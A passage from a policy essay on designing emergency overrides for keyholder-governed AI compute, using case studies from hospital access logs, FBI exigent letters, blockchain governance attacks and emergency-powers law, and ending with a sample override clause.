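Many Norwegian hospitals allow two kinds of exception to their access rules. The general kind is for legitimate needs that the rules don't cover, and the user picks a reason from a list. The other is emergency access, which some staff call "blue light" and which is meant only for real emergencies. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control, Hystad (2014) counted uses of both kinds at a hospital trust in southern Norway in August and September 2013. Staff used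 an exception 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day.

| Reason recorded | Times used |
|---|---|
| Internal control and quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 |
| All other reasons | 4,323 |

Hystad also quotes Røstad's figures for eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff there used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record openings. They used emergency access only 67 times.

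Most of this was probably honest work that the access rules did not fit, but so much honest use makes dishonest use hard to find. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Oslo University Hospital tried out software that looks for suspicious patterns, and it gave a very high score to only 150 of about 7.3 million record openings. The hospital passed just 29 of those to managers. Hystad thought the gap between the survey answers and the software's results needed investigating. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, later got better results from similar methods, but on simulated logs, which are a much easier test.

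Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the record systems of four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014. It reported in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* that the software at all four accepted any word or character as a reason for using an exception to open a record. None of the trusts checked its logs systematically on its own initiative, and the few checks they made mostly followed patients' requests. The auditors concluded that a hospital would discover snooping almost by chance. At two of the trusts, staff had borrowed one another's passwords, so the log could name the wrong person. At a third, when one employee used the general exception, other staff could open the same record for the next 24 hours.

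Logging also deterred some people who had good reason to look. In one of the surveys, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would log the access. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading such information. An official who feared punishment for misjudging an emergency might likewise hesitate to use a needed override.

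Overrides of governed compute should be far rarer than exceptions in a hospital, so a reviewer could examine each one. It is somewhat encouraging that hospital staff used the true emergency access sparingly, but they may have done so only because an easier exception was available. In a long war, engineers waiting for approval of weekly model updates would have the same reason as the hospital staff to treat an exception as the normal way to get access. A single wrongful use of a large stock of chips could also affect a whole country, whereas wrongly opening a medical record usually harms one patient's privacy.

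### The FBI's "exigent letters"

Under American law, the FBI can get telephone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, which a senior official can issue without a judge. In certain emergencies, a phone company may also hand over records voluntarily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agents in New York needed records of the hijackers' calls quickly. They began sending phone companies "exigent letters", in which they cited urgent circumstances and promised that a subpoena would follow.

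The practice continued after the emergency had passed. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated it and reported in January 2010. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2010) summarised the findings for Congress. Between March 2003 and November 2006, one unit at FBI headquarters issued at least 722 exigent letters covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Some concerned urgent investigations, but many did not. In most of the letters, the unit claimed that agents had already requested subpoenas, and in most cases this was false.

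The unit then began to get records without even these letters. It obtained records on at least 3,500 numbers by asking for them by email, by telephone, in person or on post-it notes. Phone company employees also gave agents "sneak peeks", describing what the records contained or letting agents look at their screens. One senior counterterrorism official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room".

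The phone companies should have been a check, since agents needed their cooperation to get anything. But three of them had placed employees in the FBI unit's offices to speed up urgent requests. Agents came to regard these employees as part of the team, and employees of all three companies sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves for agents to sign. Keyholders who sat in a ministry's crisis centre to approve requests quickly might be influenced in the same way.

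Review inside the FBI failed as well. The letters needed no approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. The lawyers later told the unit to change the wording but approved continued use. Staff told investigators that they had inherited the practice, or had assumed that someone else had reviewed the letters. The law did not allow the FBI to issue national security letters for records it already had, but in 2006, after the inspector general began asking questions, it issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover such records, some from more than three years earlier.

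The FBI also misused exigent letters outside terrorism cases. In one investigation of a press leak, it used an exigent letter to get reporters' telephone records and kept them in a database for over three years. The FBI stopped using exigent letters only after the inspector general's first report in March 2007. It later deleted the records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

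A chip that checks signatures would not accept a promise to send one later, but an override that lets chips run before the approvals arrive would repeat the arrangement that the FBI abused. Most of the agents seem to have wanted to do their jobs faster. Nobody stopped them, nobody in the unit made sure that the promised subpoenas arrived, and the backlog grew for years.

### Forged emergency requests

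The exigent letters came from real agents, but technology companies have also given data to criminals posing as police. American law lets a company release some customer data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The criminals exploit this rule by forging requests that describe such a danger.

Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta, the owner of Facebook, had given customers' home addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to such impostors in mid-2021. Some of the requests came from hacked police email accounts. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using this method more often.

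Companies are under pressure to agree to emergency requests for data, because someone could die if they refuse a genuine one. Meta received about 21,700 such requests in the first half of 2021 and provided at least some data in 77% of cases. Apple received 1,162 from 29 countries in the second half of 2020 and provided data in 93%. These figures do not separate forged requests from real ones, though presumably most were real. With so many requests, companies have to rely heavily on employees' quick judgements about police forces they may never have dealt with.

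Faking a request to keyholders would be harder, because they would probably receive requests from only a few agencies and could exchange cryptographic keys with them in advance. A signature is much harder to forge than an email. But an intruder who stole an agency's signing key could send requests that passed every technical check, just as messages from a hacked police account passed as real. The official whose key was stolen would then appear in the log as the sender. Keyholders might notice the fraud if they telephoned that official on a known number before signing, but an override that bypassed them would remove this check.

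### Compound and Beanstalk

The blockchain lending service Compound suffered because it had no suitable emergency power, while the blockchain currency project Beanstalk suffered because its emergency power was too easy to capture. In both projects, holders of certain tokens voted on changes to the software, and the blockchain automatically carried out any change that passed.

At the end of September 2021, Compound's voters approved an update with a mistake in it. Compound rewarded its users with a token called COMP, and the update let some of them claim far more than they were due. Customers' deposits were safe, but Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, estimated that up to about 280,000 COMP were at risk, worth more than $80 million at the time. Everyone could see the fault, but nobody could repair it quickly because any change had to go through two days of review, about three days of voting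 and two more days of waiting.

Compound had a form of break-glass access. A small group of keyholders could pause new loans and some other functions, but not the rewards. On 3 October, before a repair could get through the process, someone used a function open to anyone to release about 202,000 more COMP, worth more than $60 million, into the faulty contract. The repair took effect around 9 October. Some recipients returned their tokens, so the final loss was smaller than the amount at risk. Pausing the rewards within the first three days would have kept the second batch safe.

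Beanstalk's voters normally had about a week to consider a change. An emergency procedure cut this to one day if two-thirds of the voting power agreed. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a "flash loan", which must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal through the emergency procedure, took the funds and repaid the loan.

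Beanstalk estimated that its users lost about $77 million in outside assets. A widely quoted figure of $182 million also includes Beanstalk's own tokens, which lost almost all their value. The attacker did not forge anything or steal a key. The votes were valid under Beanstalk's rules because the software counted whatever each person held at that moment. The proposal was public throughout the one-day wait, but nobody stopped it.

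Compound was too slow and Beanstalk too fast, but what their emergency powers could do probably mattered more. Compound only needed to stop a payment, while Beanstalk's procedure could make any change, including one that emptied the accounts. A power that could only pause payments would have helped Compound without being any use to Beanstalk's attacker. Unfortunately, an override of governed compute has to start something, so it looks more like Beanstalk's procedure than the pause Compound lacked.

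Nobody can borrow a judge's signing key for a few seconds, as happened with the votes at Beanstalk. But if a government replaced keyholders and the system recognised the new keys at once, the hardware would accept the new keyholders' signatures just as Beanstalk's software accepted the borrowed votes. The damage would be harder to undo than at Compound, which could at least ask for its tokens back.

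Attackers can gain control of a smaller group of signers without borrowing any money. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, was robbed in April 2026, reportedly because two of its five signers could use its administrative powers with no waiting period. If so, the attackers only had to deceive or compromise two people, and the other three had no time to object. Drift presumably wanted its signers to be able to act quickly, and any government drafting an override would want the same.

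### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

Critics of government access to encrypted messages make a more general case against exceptions. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other specialists in computer security and policy responded to British and American officials who wanted "exceptional access", meaning that companies would be able to unlock customers' messages for the police. They argued that a company would have to keep keys it would otherwise delete, so one theft could expose years of messages. They also argued that the added complexity would create new flaws, that whoever stored the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign spies, and that if one government got access, others would demand it too.

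In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen with a warrant. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, much as keyholders would share control over governed compute. In 1994 Matt Blaze, later one of the paper's co-authors, found that users could make the chip work without giving the authorities usable access. The project failed. Splitting the keys between two agencies did not protect against the flaw Blaze found, which was in the chip's own checks.

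In Greece, intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 people in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the part of the system that managed and recorded lawful wiretaps, so the intruders could tap calls without leaving the usual records. In a similar case, American officials said in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

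Much of this applies to an override, though the point about deleted keys does not, because a key that unlocks chips does not reveal old messages. Foreign spies would want an emergency key, as would a faction at home. Other countries that shared control over the chips would probably ask for emergency keys of their own. But unlike an encrypted message, which can be secure without any outside keys, governed compute depends on outside keys from the beginning, so an override adds to a risk that already exists.

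Defenders of exceptional access reply that a narrow version, with good records, can be worth the danger. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, argued in 2018 that companies could guard an access key the same way they already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, which a thief could use to do enormous damage. That same year, the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a design that would work only for police who had physically held the phone for a set period, such as 72 hours, so nobody could use it to watch millions of people at once.

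The critics' best answer to Ozzie is that a few trusted employees use an update key only occasionally, while police forces would make thousands of requests a year, which would make access routine. This objection is weaker for governed compute, where a government might need an override once in several years. But Savage's main safeguard, a 72-hour wait, would be hard to adopt. Arbitrum's council took less time than that to freeze the stolen ether, and an override that slow would be of little use in a cyberattack.

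The reply also depends on someone reading the records. Norway's code of practice for health data requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal procedure. At the trust Hystad studied, that meant about three uses a day, which one person could check. But the trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined rarely looked at their logs unless a patient asked. The FBI also stopped only after outside pressure. Narrow access with good records is therefore a reasonable defence only where someone independent of the user has the duty and the power to check each use.

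## How could an override be made hard to abuse?

Nobody appears to have published detailed rules for overriding the keyholders of AI compute, so the best models for safeguards come from blockchains, constitutions and surveillance law. Some safeguards make it harder to start an override without good cause. Others limit what whoever uses it can do afterwards. Those limits matter more for AI than for most emergency powers because a few days of computing can have permanent results.

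### A trigger that software can check

Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025) suggests a trigger for blockchains that does not depend on anyone declaring an emergency. It applies to networks that run on top of Ethereum and regularly report their users' new balances to it. Three separate systems check each report. One relies on a mathematical proof, another on a trusted chip, and the third gives outsiders seven days to challenge the report. If the proof and the trusted chip both approve a report, it becomes final at once.

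A security council like Arbitrum's could change the proof system or the challenge system only after a 30-day delay. Buterin raises the possibility of letting the council skip this delay to repair a system that "provably disagrees with itself", for example by approving two different sets of balances after the same transactions. Software can check for such a contradiction, so the council could not invent one.

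This trigger would miss many real faults. A proof system that made the same mistake every time would never contradict itself, so the council would have to wait 30 days to repair it. But Buterin lets the council change the trusted-chip system without delay, because that system can't make a report final without support from one of the others. An override of governed compute could work similarly if it lowered the number of signatures needed, but never to zero.

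An override's trigger will usually need a person's judgement as well as a measurement, because few national emergencies leave evidence as clear as a contradiction in a proof. For example, meters can show that a city has lost power, but not whether the cause was hackers, a storm or the government's own engineers.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, reached a similar view in an October 2026 article on the emergency powers of American state governors. The institute worries that fear of AI will make such powers routine before any emergency happens. In a poll it cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. The article proposes that before declaring an AI emergency, governors should need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent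 of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's internal warning that no outsider had examined.

### A declarer who is not the user

The Roman Republic separated the person who declared an emergency from the person who gained power from it. In a crisis, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls, who normally governed, to name a dictator with wide military and police powers. The consul could not name himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was serious. A dictator served for at most six months and depended on the Senate for money. The Romans named about ninety dictators in roughly three centuries, and none appears to have stayed past his term.

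A consul could still choose a dictator he expected to control. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost most of a fleet, named a former clerk, Claudius Glicia, who had to resign at once. The system broke down completely when generals commanded armies loyal to them personally. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC.

For governed compute, the same principle would let an electricity regulator certify that the power grid was under attack, but would not let the army certify its own need for chips. A leader might respond by dismissing the regulator and appointing a friend. This would be less useful if the chips held the regulator's public key and only the normal threshold of keyholders could replace it, because the chips would reject the new regulator's signature. This protection fails if the old regulator hands over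 the private key or signs under threat.

### Limits on size, model and purpose

An emergency licence can cover a fixed amount of computing, which chips like Petrie's can enforce through their usage allowance. For example, a licence could be limited to 1,000 H100 chips for 72 hours. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could carry out about 10²³ operations, roughly a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is far too little to train a leading 2026 model from scratch, but more than enough to retrain an existing model to ignore its safety rules. The chips could also run about 6,000 copies of a finished model for the three days, if every eight chips can run 50 copies.

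A cap on each licence does little if a ministry can get a new licence every week, so there should also be a cap on the yearly total.

Limiting which models can run would probably do more to prevent abuse. FlexHEG-type hardware could check each program against a list of approved models and block everything else, including training. Limits on what the models are used for are much harder to enforce, because the chips can't distinguish between finding flaws in a power grid's software for engineers to repair and finding them for hackers to exploit. A written purpose is still useful, because a court could later compare it with the records.

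The Cato Institute recommends that legislatures list the emergency powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws. A governor who took over a private data centre and ran it without the keyholders' approval would be commandeering property, though Cato's proposals are not about keyholders.

### Expiry and the question of who must act

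Automatic expiry suits governed compute well because the chips already stop when a licence runs out. The Cato Institute suggests that a governor's emergency declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short time, such as 14 days, and that each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. It points to reforms that followed the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Emergency laws usually set much longer periods than an override would need. Many cyber operations would be over well within 14 days, so an override should expire after hours or a few days.

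A deadline does little if the person who holds the power can extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue, so Congress has to act to stop a president who keeps renewing one. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, without the president's signature. Congress lost this power because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. The House of Representatives had used a clause in immigration law to cancel an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the United States after his visa expired. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

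The same reasoning applied to the resolutions in the National Emergencies Act, and in 1985 Congress replaced them with resolutions that the president can veto. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is why Congress's two attempts to end Trump's border emergency failed. Presidents have extended some emergencies for decades through yearly notices. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

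Senator Mike Lee and others have proposed that emergencies should end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them. The president could then neither extend an emergency alone nor use a veto to keep one going. *Chadha* would be no obstacle because continuing an emergency would take an ordinary law. An override could follow the same rule, with the chips stopping after a set time unless someone other than its user approves an extension.

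### Rising majorities

Even a vote to renew can become routine. To prevent this, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay about terrorist attacks, that Congress reauthorise emergencies at fixed intervals by increasingly large majorities, as summarised in a *Yale Law Journal* *Editor's Note* (2004). In The American Prospect, he suggested letting a president act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority of both houses could then extend the emergency for two months, but the next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. He said he wasn't committed to these exact figures.

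Ackerman argues that almost every politician will support emergency measures just after an attack, when opposing them looks disloyal. Under his proposal, a smaller and smaller minority can end the measures as time passes. A president who knows the opposition's votes will soon be needed has a reason to use the powers mildly, but perhaps also a reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all documents.

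With seven keyholders, a simple majority means four signatures, 60% and 70% both mean five, and 80% means six. The intervals would have to shrink from months to days. Once six signatures are required, any two keyholders could end a legitimate defence by refusing to sign, which could be dangerous in a war that lasts more than a few months. The system also assumes that the people voting are free. If a leader arrests opponents, the leader's share of those present rises, so the rule should count votes against the full membership.

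Ackerman's critics Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge had a broader objection. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), they opposed a separate set of constitutional rules for emergencies. Ackerman himself recognised that elaborate emergency machinery could tempt officials to use it in middling crises. The same could happen with an override, particularly if using it were quicker and easier than asking the keyholders.

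### What expiry cannot undo

An expired licence stops the chips but does not affect anything they have already produced. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that anyone with access can copy like any other file. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could send to another building in under half an hour. A few AI servers without locks could then run the model for years after the licence expired.

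Completed operations are just as permanent. If a ministry has already stolen an opponent's files, planted malicious code in a foreign network or drawn up a list of people to arrest, keyholders who refuse to renew its licence can only prevent further operations.

The simplest remedy is to ban training under an override. If training were essential, the hardware might encrypt the new weights so that they ran only on governed chips until the keyholders approved the model. Nobody has shown that this would work against a government that has the chips in its own building. A model's outputs are even harder to restrict, because defenders need to read them immediately.

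### An alarm that nobody can silence

Publicity would not reverse any of this, but it could get opponents, journalists and judges involved while there was still something to stop. The hard part is ensuring that whoever uses an override cannot suppress the alarm.

Web browsers have a good model for this. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a trusted company vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 intruders broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran, and nobody noticed for weeks. Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for false certificates. Since 2018 its Chrome browser has rejected new certificates without signed receipts from such logs.

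Governed chips could likewise reject an emergency licence unless it came with receipts from, for example, two of three public logs, at least one of them abroad. A minister could order officials to keep quiet, but the chips would not run without the receipts.

In the web system, a receipt is a promise to publish the certificate within a day, and a dishonest log operator might break that promise. For an override, the log would therefore have to publish the entry before signing the receipt. A network failure could also keep receipts from reaching the data centre during the emergency, so it would need satellite or radio links. Publishing the override might also warn an attacker. The log could reduce this risk by publishing only the number of chips, the time limit and the signers' names, while a court kept the details. Even a perfect alarm helps only if someone who receives it has the power to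 act, as the public but unopposed proposal at Beanstalk showed.

### Review after the fact

Since 1978, American surveillance law has allowed officials to act first and seek a judge's approval later. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must inform a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court at the time and then apply for an order. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned as evidence. The deadline for applying was originally 24 hours, but was extended to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

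A judge reviewing a surveillance application usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Those were not emergency cases, so officials had more time to get the facts right than they would during an attack. Whoever reviews an override should therefore hear from a lawyer who argues against the government and see records that come directly from the chips.

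Article 5(3) of the European Union's AI Act has a stricter version of the same idea. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public places need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. If urgency justifies it, they may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. But the article sets no deadline for the decision, and deleting the data would not undo any arrests police had already made with it.

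Courts can take a very long time to decide if they have no deadline. In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That Act gives the president extensive economic powers after he declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump could change the tariffs much faster than courts could review them. In April, he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% the next day.

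Lower courts ruled against the tariffs during 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force while the government appealed. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By then, importers had been paying them for about a year. The decision depended on the Act's list of powers, which does not mention tariffs, rather than on whether the emergencies were real. This is a good reason to give an override a short, exact list of permitted uses, which judges may find easier to enforce than a general requirement that the danger be genuine.

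Undoing the tariffs has been even slower. According to Financial Express' *US begins disbursing $20.6 billion in tariff refunds after SCOTUS ruling*, importers had paid roughly $166 billion on 53 million shipments, and the customs agency admitted overstating its early progress by about $10 billion. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* that the government had repaid more than $115 billion as of August. In November, lawyers were still asking a court to order refunds for all 330,000-plus importers, while the administration wanted to pay only those that had sued.

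After the ruling, the administration used other legal grounds to impose a temporary 10% tariff, which it later replaced with tariffs on 60 trading partners, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration just handed out $100,000,000,000 in 'Liberation Day' tariff refunds*. A government that lost a case about an override might similarly turn to a different emergency law. A court can order refunds for an unlawful tariff, but it has no comparable remedy for a completed cyber operation.

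### Gross and Holmes on breaking the rules

All these safeguards assume that the law should specify when officials may use an override. The law professor Oren Gross doubts that emergency powers belong in the law at all. His *Chaos and Rules* (2003) argues that such powers spread into ordinary life. Courts apply rulings from terrorism cases to common crimes, legislatures move emergency provisions into permanent law with little debate, and institutions created for a crisis continue long after it ends.

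Gross would keep the ordinary law strict and accept that officials will sometimes break it to prevent a catastrophe. Those officials must then openly admit what they did and let the public judge them. A legislature might pass a law to protect them from prosecution, or voters might re-elect a president who had made the illegal act part of the campaign. They might also have to resign or stand trial. Because officials can't be sure of forgiveness, Gross expects them to break the law only when the danger seems to justify the risk. His example is police who torture a suspect to find a bomb in a shopping mall. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, and the victim might still receive compensation even if the public approved of the officers' actions.

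Gross acknowledges in his later essay *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* that critics have accused him of encouraging lawlessness. Ackerman feared that officials who treated lawbreaking as a virtue might stir up public panic so they could keep doing it. The public may also be unable to refuse. In July 1934, Hitler's cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring his recent killings of rivals legal.

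Gross's approach is also harder to apply to governed compute. Police can break the law against torture whenever they choose, but an official can't get past a cryptographic lock just by accepting responsibility. Someone would have to build a working key that nobody was allowed to use. An honest official would have to risk prison to use it in a real emergency, while someone planning a power grab would expect to control the prosecutors.

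*In Case of Emergency* (2009), by Stephen Holmes, another law professor, describes two nurses who rushed in to give Holmes's daughter a blood transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag while the other read it from the patient's chart, and then they swapped and read both again. They took the time to do this, despite the urgency, because they knew how dangerous a mistake would be. Holmes argues that urgency is often a reason to follow rehearsed rules, since frightened people freeze, fixate on one threat and miss another, or refuse to admit an error.

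Holmes accepts that some rules do harm. He cites a federal office that banned a five-step checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent, even though the checklist had helped intensive care units in Michigan cut bloodstream infections by two-thirds within three months. He also considers the objection that medical emergencies are alike, while a terrorist attack may be completely new. He answers that people react in predictable ways even to unpredictable dangers.

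Holmes was writing mainly against lawyers who wanted to free the president from legal limits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gross also wants to keep those limits, and wants officials to face consequences for breaking them. Neither would like a clause that let a president use governed compute "as necessary", but they disagree about whether people can write useful rules before they know what the emergency will be.

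For most overrides, Holmes has the better argument. Nobody can predict every attack, but keyholders can rehearse the steps common to every request, such as confirming who is calling, reading back the name of the model and the number of chips, and checking when the licence ends. Two keyholders could complete these steps in a few minutes. Gross's approach is more useful for an emergency that the rules do not cover. The law could leave that case out, and an official who persuaded or forced keyholders to sign anyway would have to explain that publicly and face the consequences.

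### A sample clause

The following clause combines these safeguards for a system with a normal threshold of 4 of 7. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Any two keyholders may issue an emergency licence if grid operators' meters show that at least 100,000 customers have lost power and the electricity regulator certifies that a cyberattack is the probable cause. The regulator may not use the chips.
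2. The licence covers up to 1,000 chips for 72 hours, and all emergency licences together may cover no more than 12 days a year.
3. The user may run only models that the keyholders have already approved for protecting the power grid, and may not train any model.
4. The chips accept the licence only with receipts from two of three public logs, at least one of them abroad.
5. Five keyholders may renew the licence once for 72 hours. Any later renewal needs six.
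6. Only the normal threshold of keyholders may replace the signing key of a keyholder or the regulator.
7. The user must apply to a court within 24 hours, and the court must rule within another 48. If the court rejects the application or misses the deadline, the keyholders may not renew the licence.
8. Anyone who knowingly gives false information to obtain a licence commits a crime.

The clause makes it much easier to reach enough keyholders. If each keyholder has a 50% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least two of seven answer is about 94%, compared with 50% for at least four.

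### A real attack on the power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. They also damaged the software of some equipment and flooded call centres with fake calls. Staff restored power within about six hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

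The blackout would have met the first condition of the sample clause within minutes. A regulator could have certified the probable cause quickly, because operators had watched their cursors move by themselves. Two prepared keyholders might have issued a licence within an hour or two. The chips could then have run thousands of copies of a model to search other electricity companies for the same intruders, though they would not have restored power much sooner, since that was mostly manual work. If the search had taken longer than three days, a fifth keyholder's signature would probably not have been hard to get.

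The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months before any customer lost power, and the clause would have been less helpful during that time. If an engineer had found them in November, the regulator would have had no power loss to certify. The defenders would have needed four keyholders as usual, though they would probably have had days to find them. The clause would also exclude attacks on hospitals or water supplies. Covering these would require a measurable trigger for each, and every extra trigger would give someone another way to make a false claim.

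### An invented plot before an election

Suppose a president expects to lose an election in three weeks. The president announces that the opposition and foreign hackers are planning to black out the country on polling day, and wants to use governed compute to search citizens' private messages for the plotters. The clause does not allow this, because nobody has lost electricity, and a frightening speech or secret intelligence report does not change the meter readings.

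The president could go further and have loyal engineers cause a real blackout, much as Yoon tried to create his own emergency. The regulator and two keyholders would still have to sign. If threats made all three sign, the president would control the chips. Without the override, the president would need four keyholders, so the override makes capture somewhat easier, even though using it also requires a blackout.

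The chips could then do a lot of harm before anyone stopped them. At one message a second each, 6,000 copies could read about 1.6 billion messages in 72 hours. The public logs would alert the opposition before the search began, but the court might not rule until the third day. The list of approved models would be the best protection during those three days, because a model built only to analyse industrial control systems would be nearly useless for finding political opponents, while a general-purpose model could search messages as easily as it searched grid software.

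Two changes would make the president's plan harder to carry out without much slowing the response to a real attack. The rules could require one of the two signatures to come from a keyholder chosen by the opposition, much as Ackerman would give opposition parties control of the oversight committees. They could also make the first licence smaller, for example 100 chips for six hours, and release the full amount only after a third keyholder had seen the evidence. Investigators would still have about 600 copies of a model at first, but the president could search only about 13 million messages before needing another signature.

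## Can urgent uses be served without an override?

The sample clause above cuts the number of signatures required from four to two during an attack on the power grid. A government could instead keep the normal threshold and get approvals sooner, or reduce the number of urgent jobs that need approval. Some of these arrangements are still overrides, since an override is any arrangement that could let the chips run something the normal threshold of keyholders never approved.

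### Prior permission

A ministry could get prior permission for missile warning by giving the keyholders a finished model, its test results and a list of the chips it will run on. Four of the seven would then license that exact model. The hardware would identify it by its digital fingerprint, a number that is computed from the model file and changes if anyone alters it. If each licence lasted 90 days and the next one was due to be signed a month before expiry, the keyholders could sign up to a month late without interrupting the service. Anthropic says it offered the Pentagon an exception for missile defence, which would have served much the same purpose through a contract.

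Approving specific software in advance suits emergencies that leave no time to ask but can be handled with existing software, such as a missile attack, the first half hour of a cyberattack or an approaching storm. It does not help defenders who need a new or modified model, because the model's fingerprint would not match the approved one. Keyholders could approve a class of updates in advance, but somebody would then have to decide which updates belong to it.

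Under a narrow permission, the usual number of keyholders has approved everything the chips run, so the permission is not an override. It becomes one as the wording gets looser. If the keyholders licensed "models for national defence" with no end date, the defence minister would in effect decide what the chips ran. The permanent approval that Aarne and Petrie describe would suit a flood-forecasting model, because no keyholder could later threaten to withdraw it. It would be riskier for a general-purpose model, which may turn out to have dangerous uses that nobody noticed when it was approved.

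### Stretching "defensive cyber operations"

Cyber defence is much harder to define than missile warning. The US military's 2018 cyberspace doctrine counts "response actions" as defensive, though they take place outside the defended network and without the permission of the affected system's owner. In its cyber strategy of the same year, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward" by disrupting attacks at their source, which is often a computer in another country. There may be good military reasons for both, but keyholders who approved "defensive cyber operations" with software repairs in mind would also have approved breaking into computers abroad.

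A government could also stretch the phrase to cover operations inside its own country. In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had removed hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without telling the owners beforehand. A court had authorised this, and it probably helped the owners. A government with worse motives could claim that foreign hackers had broken into an opposition party's computers, then enter them on the pretext of protecting them.

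A safer permission would cover only named machines and a named task. For example, it might let one approved model search the control software of forty listed electricity companies for flaws. The approved program could also encrypt each finding so that only the company running the software could read it, which would prevent a ministry from collecting the flaws for its own hackers. The keyholders would have to check the companies' encryption keys themselves, because otherwise the ministry could pose as a company. Nobody appears to have built such a system for this purpose.

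Keyholders could use logs to find some of the misuse that these limits don't prevent. The chips could record whose software the model searched and who received the results, and the keyholders' staff could check a sample every week. The Norwegian hospitals kept logs that hardly anyone read, so the permission should make someone responsible for this checking. Keyholders who found misuse could refuse the next 90-day licence, or stop the use sooner if the chips also needed a short weekly confirmation.

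### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

Prior permission settles what may run, but defenders may also need more machines than they have. One answer is a reserve of compute that they can call on quickly. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates US federal science policy, set out a plan for one in *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), after the COVID-19 supercomputing consortium. By late 2021, the consortium had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects.

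The council thought the consortium had worked partly because everyone felt the same urgency and improvised. But improvising overloaded staff and took machines away from other research. The consortium also supported only open, publishable work, so it could not serve many tasks in cybersecurity, patient care and infrastructure protection.

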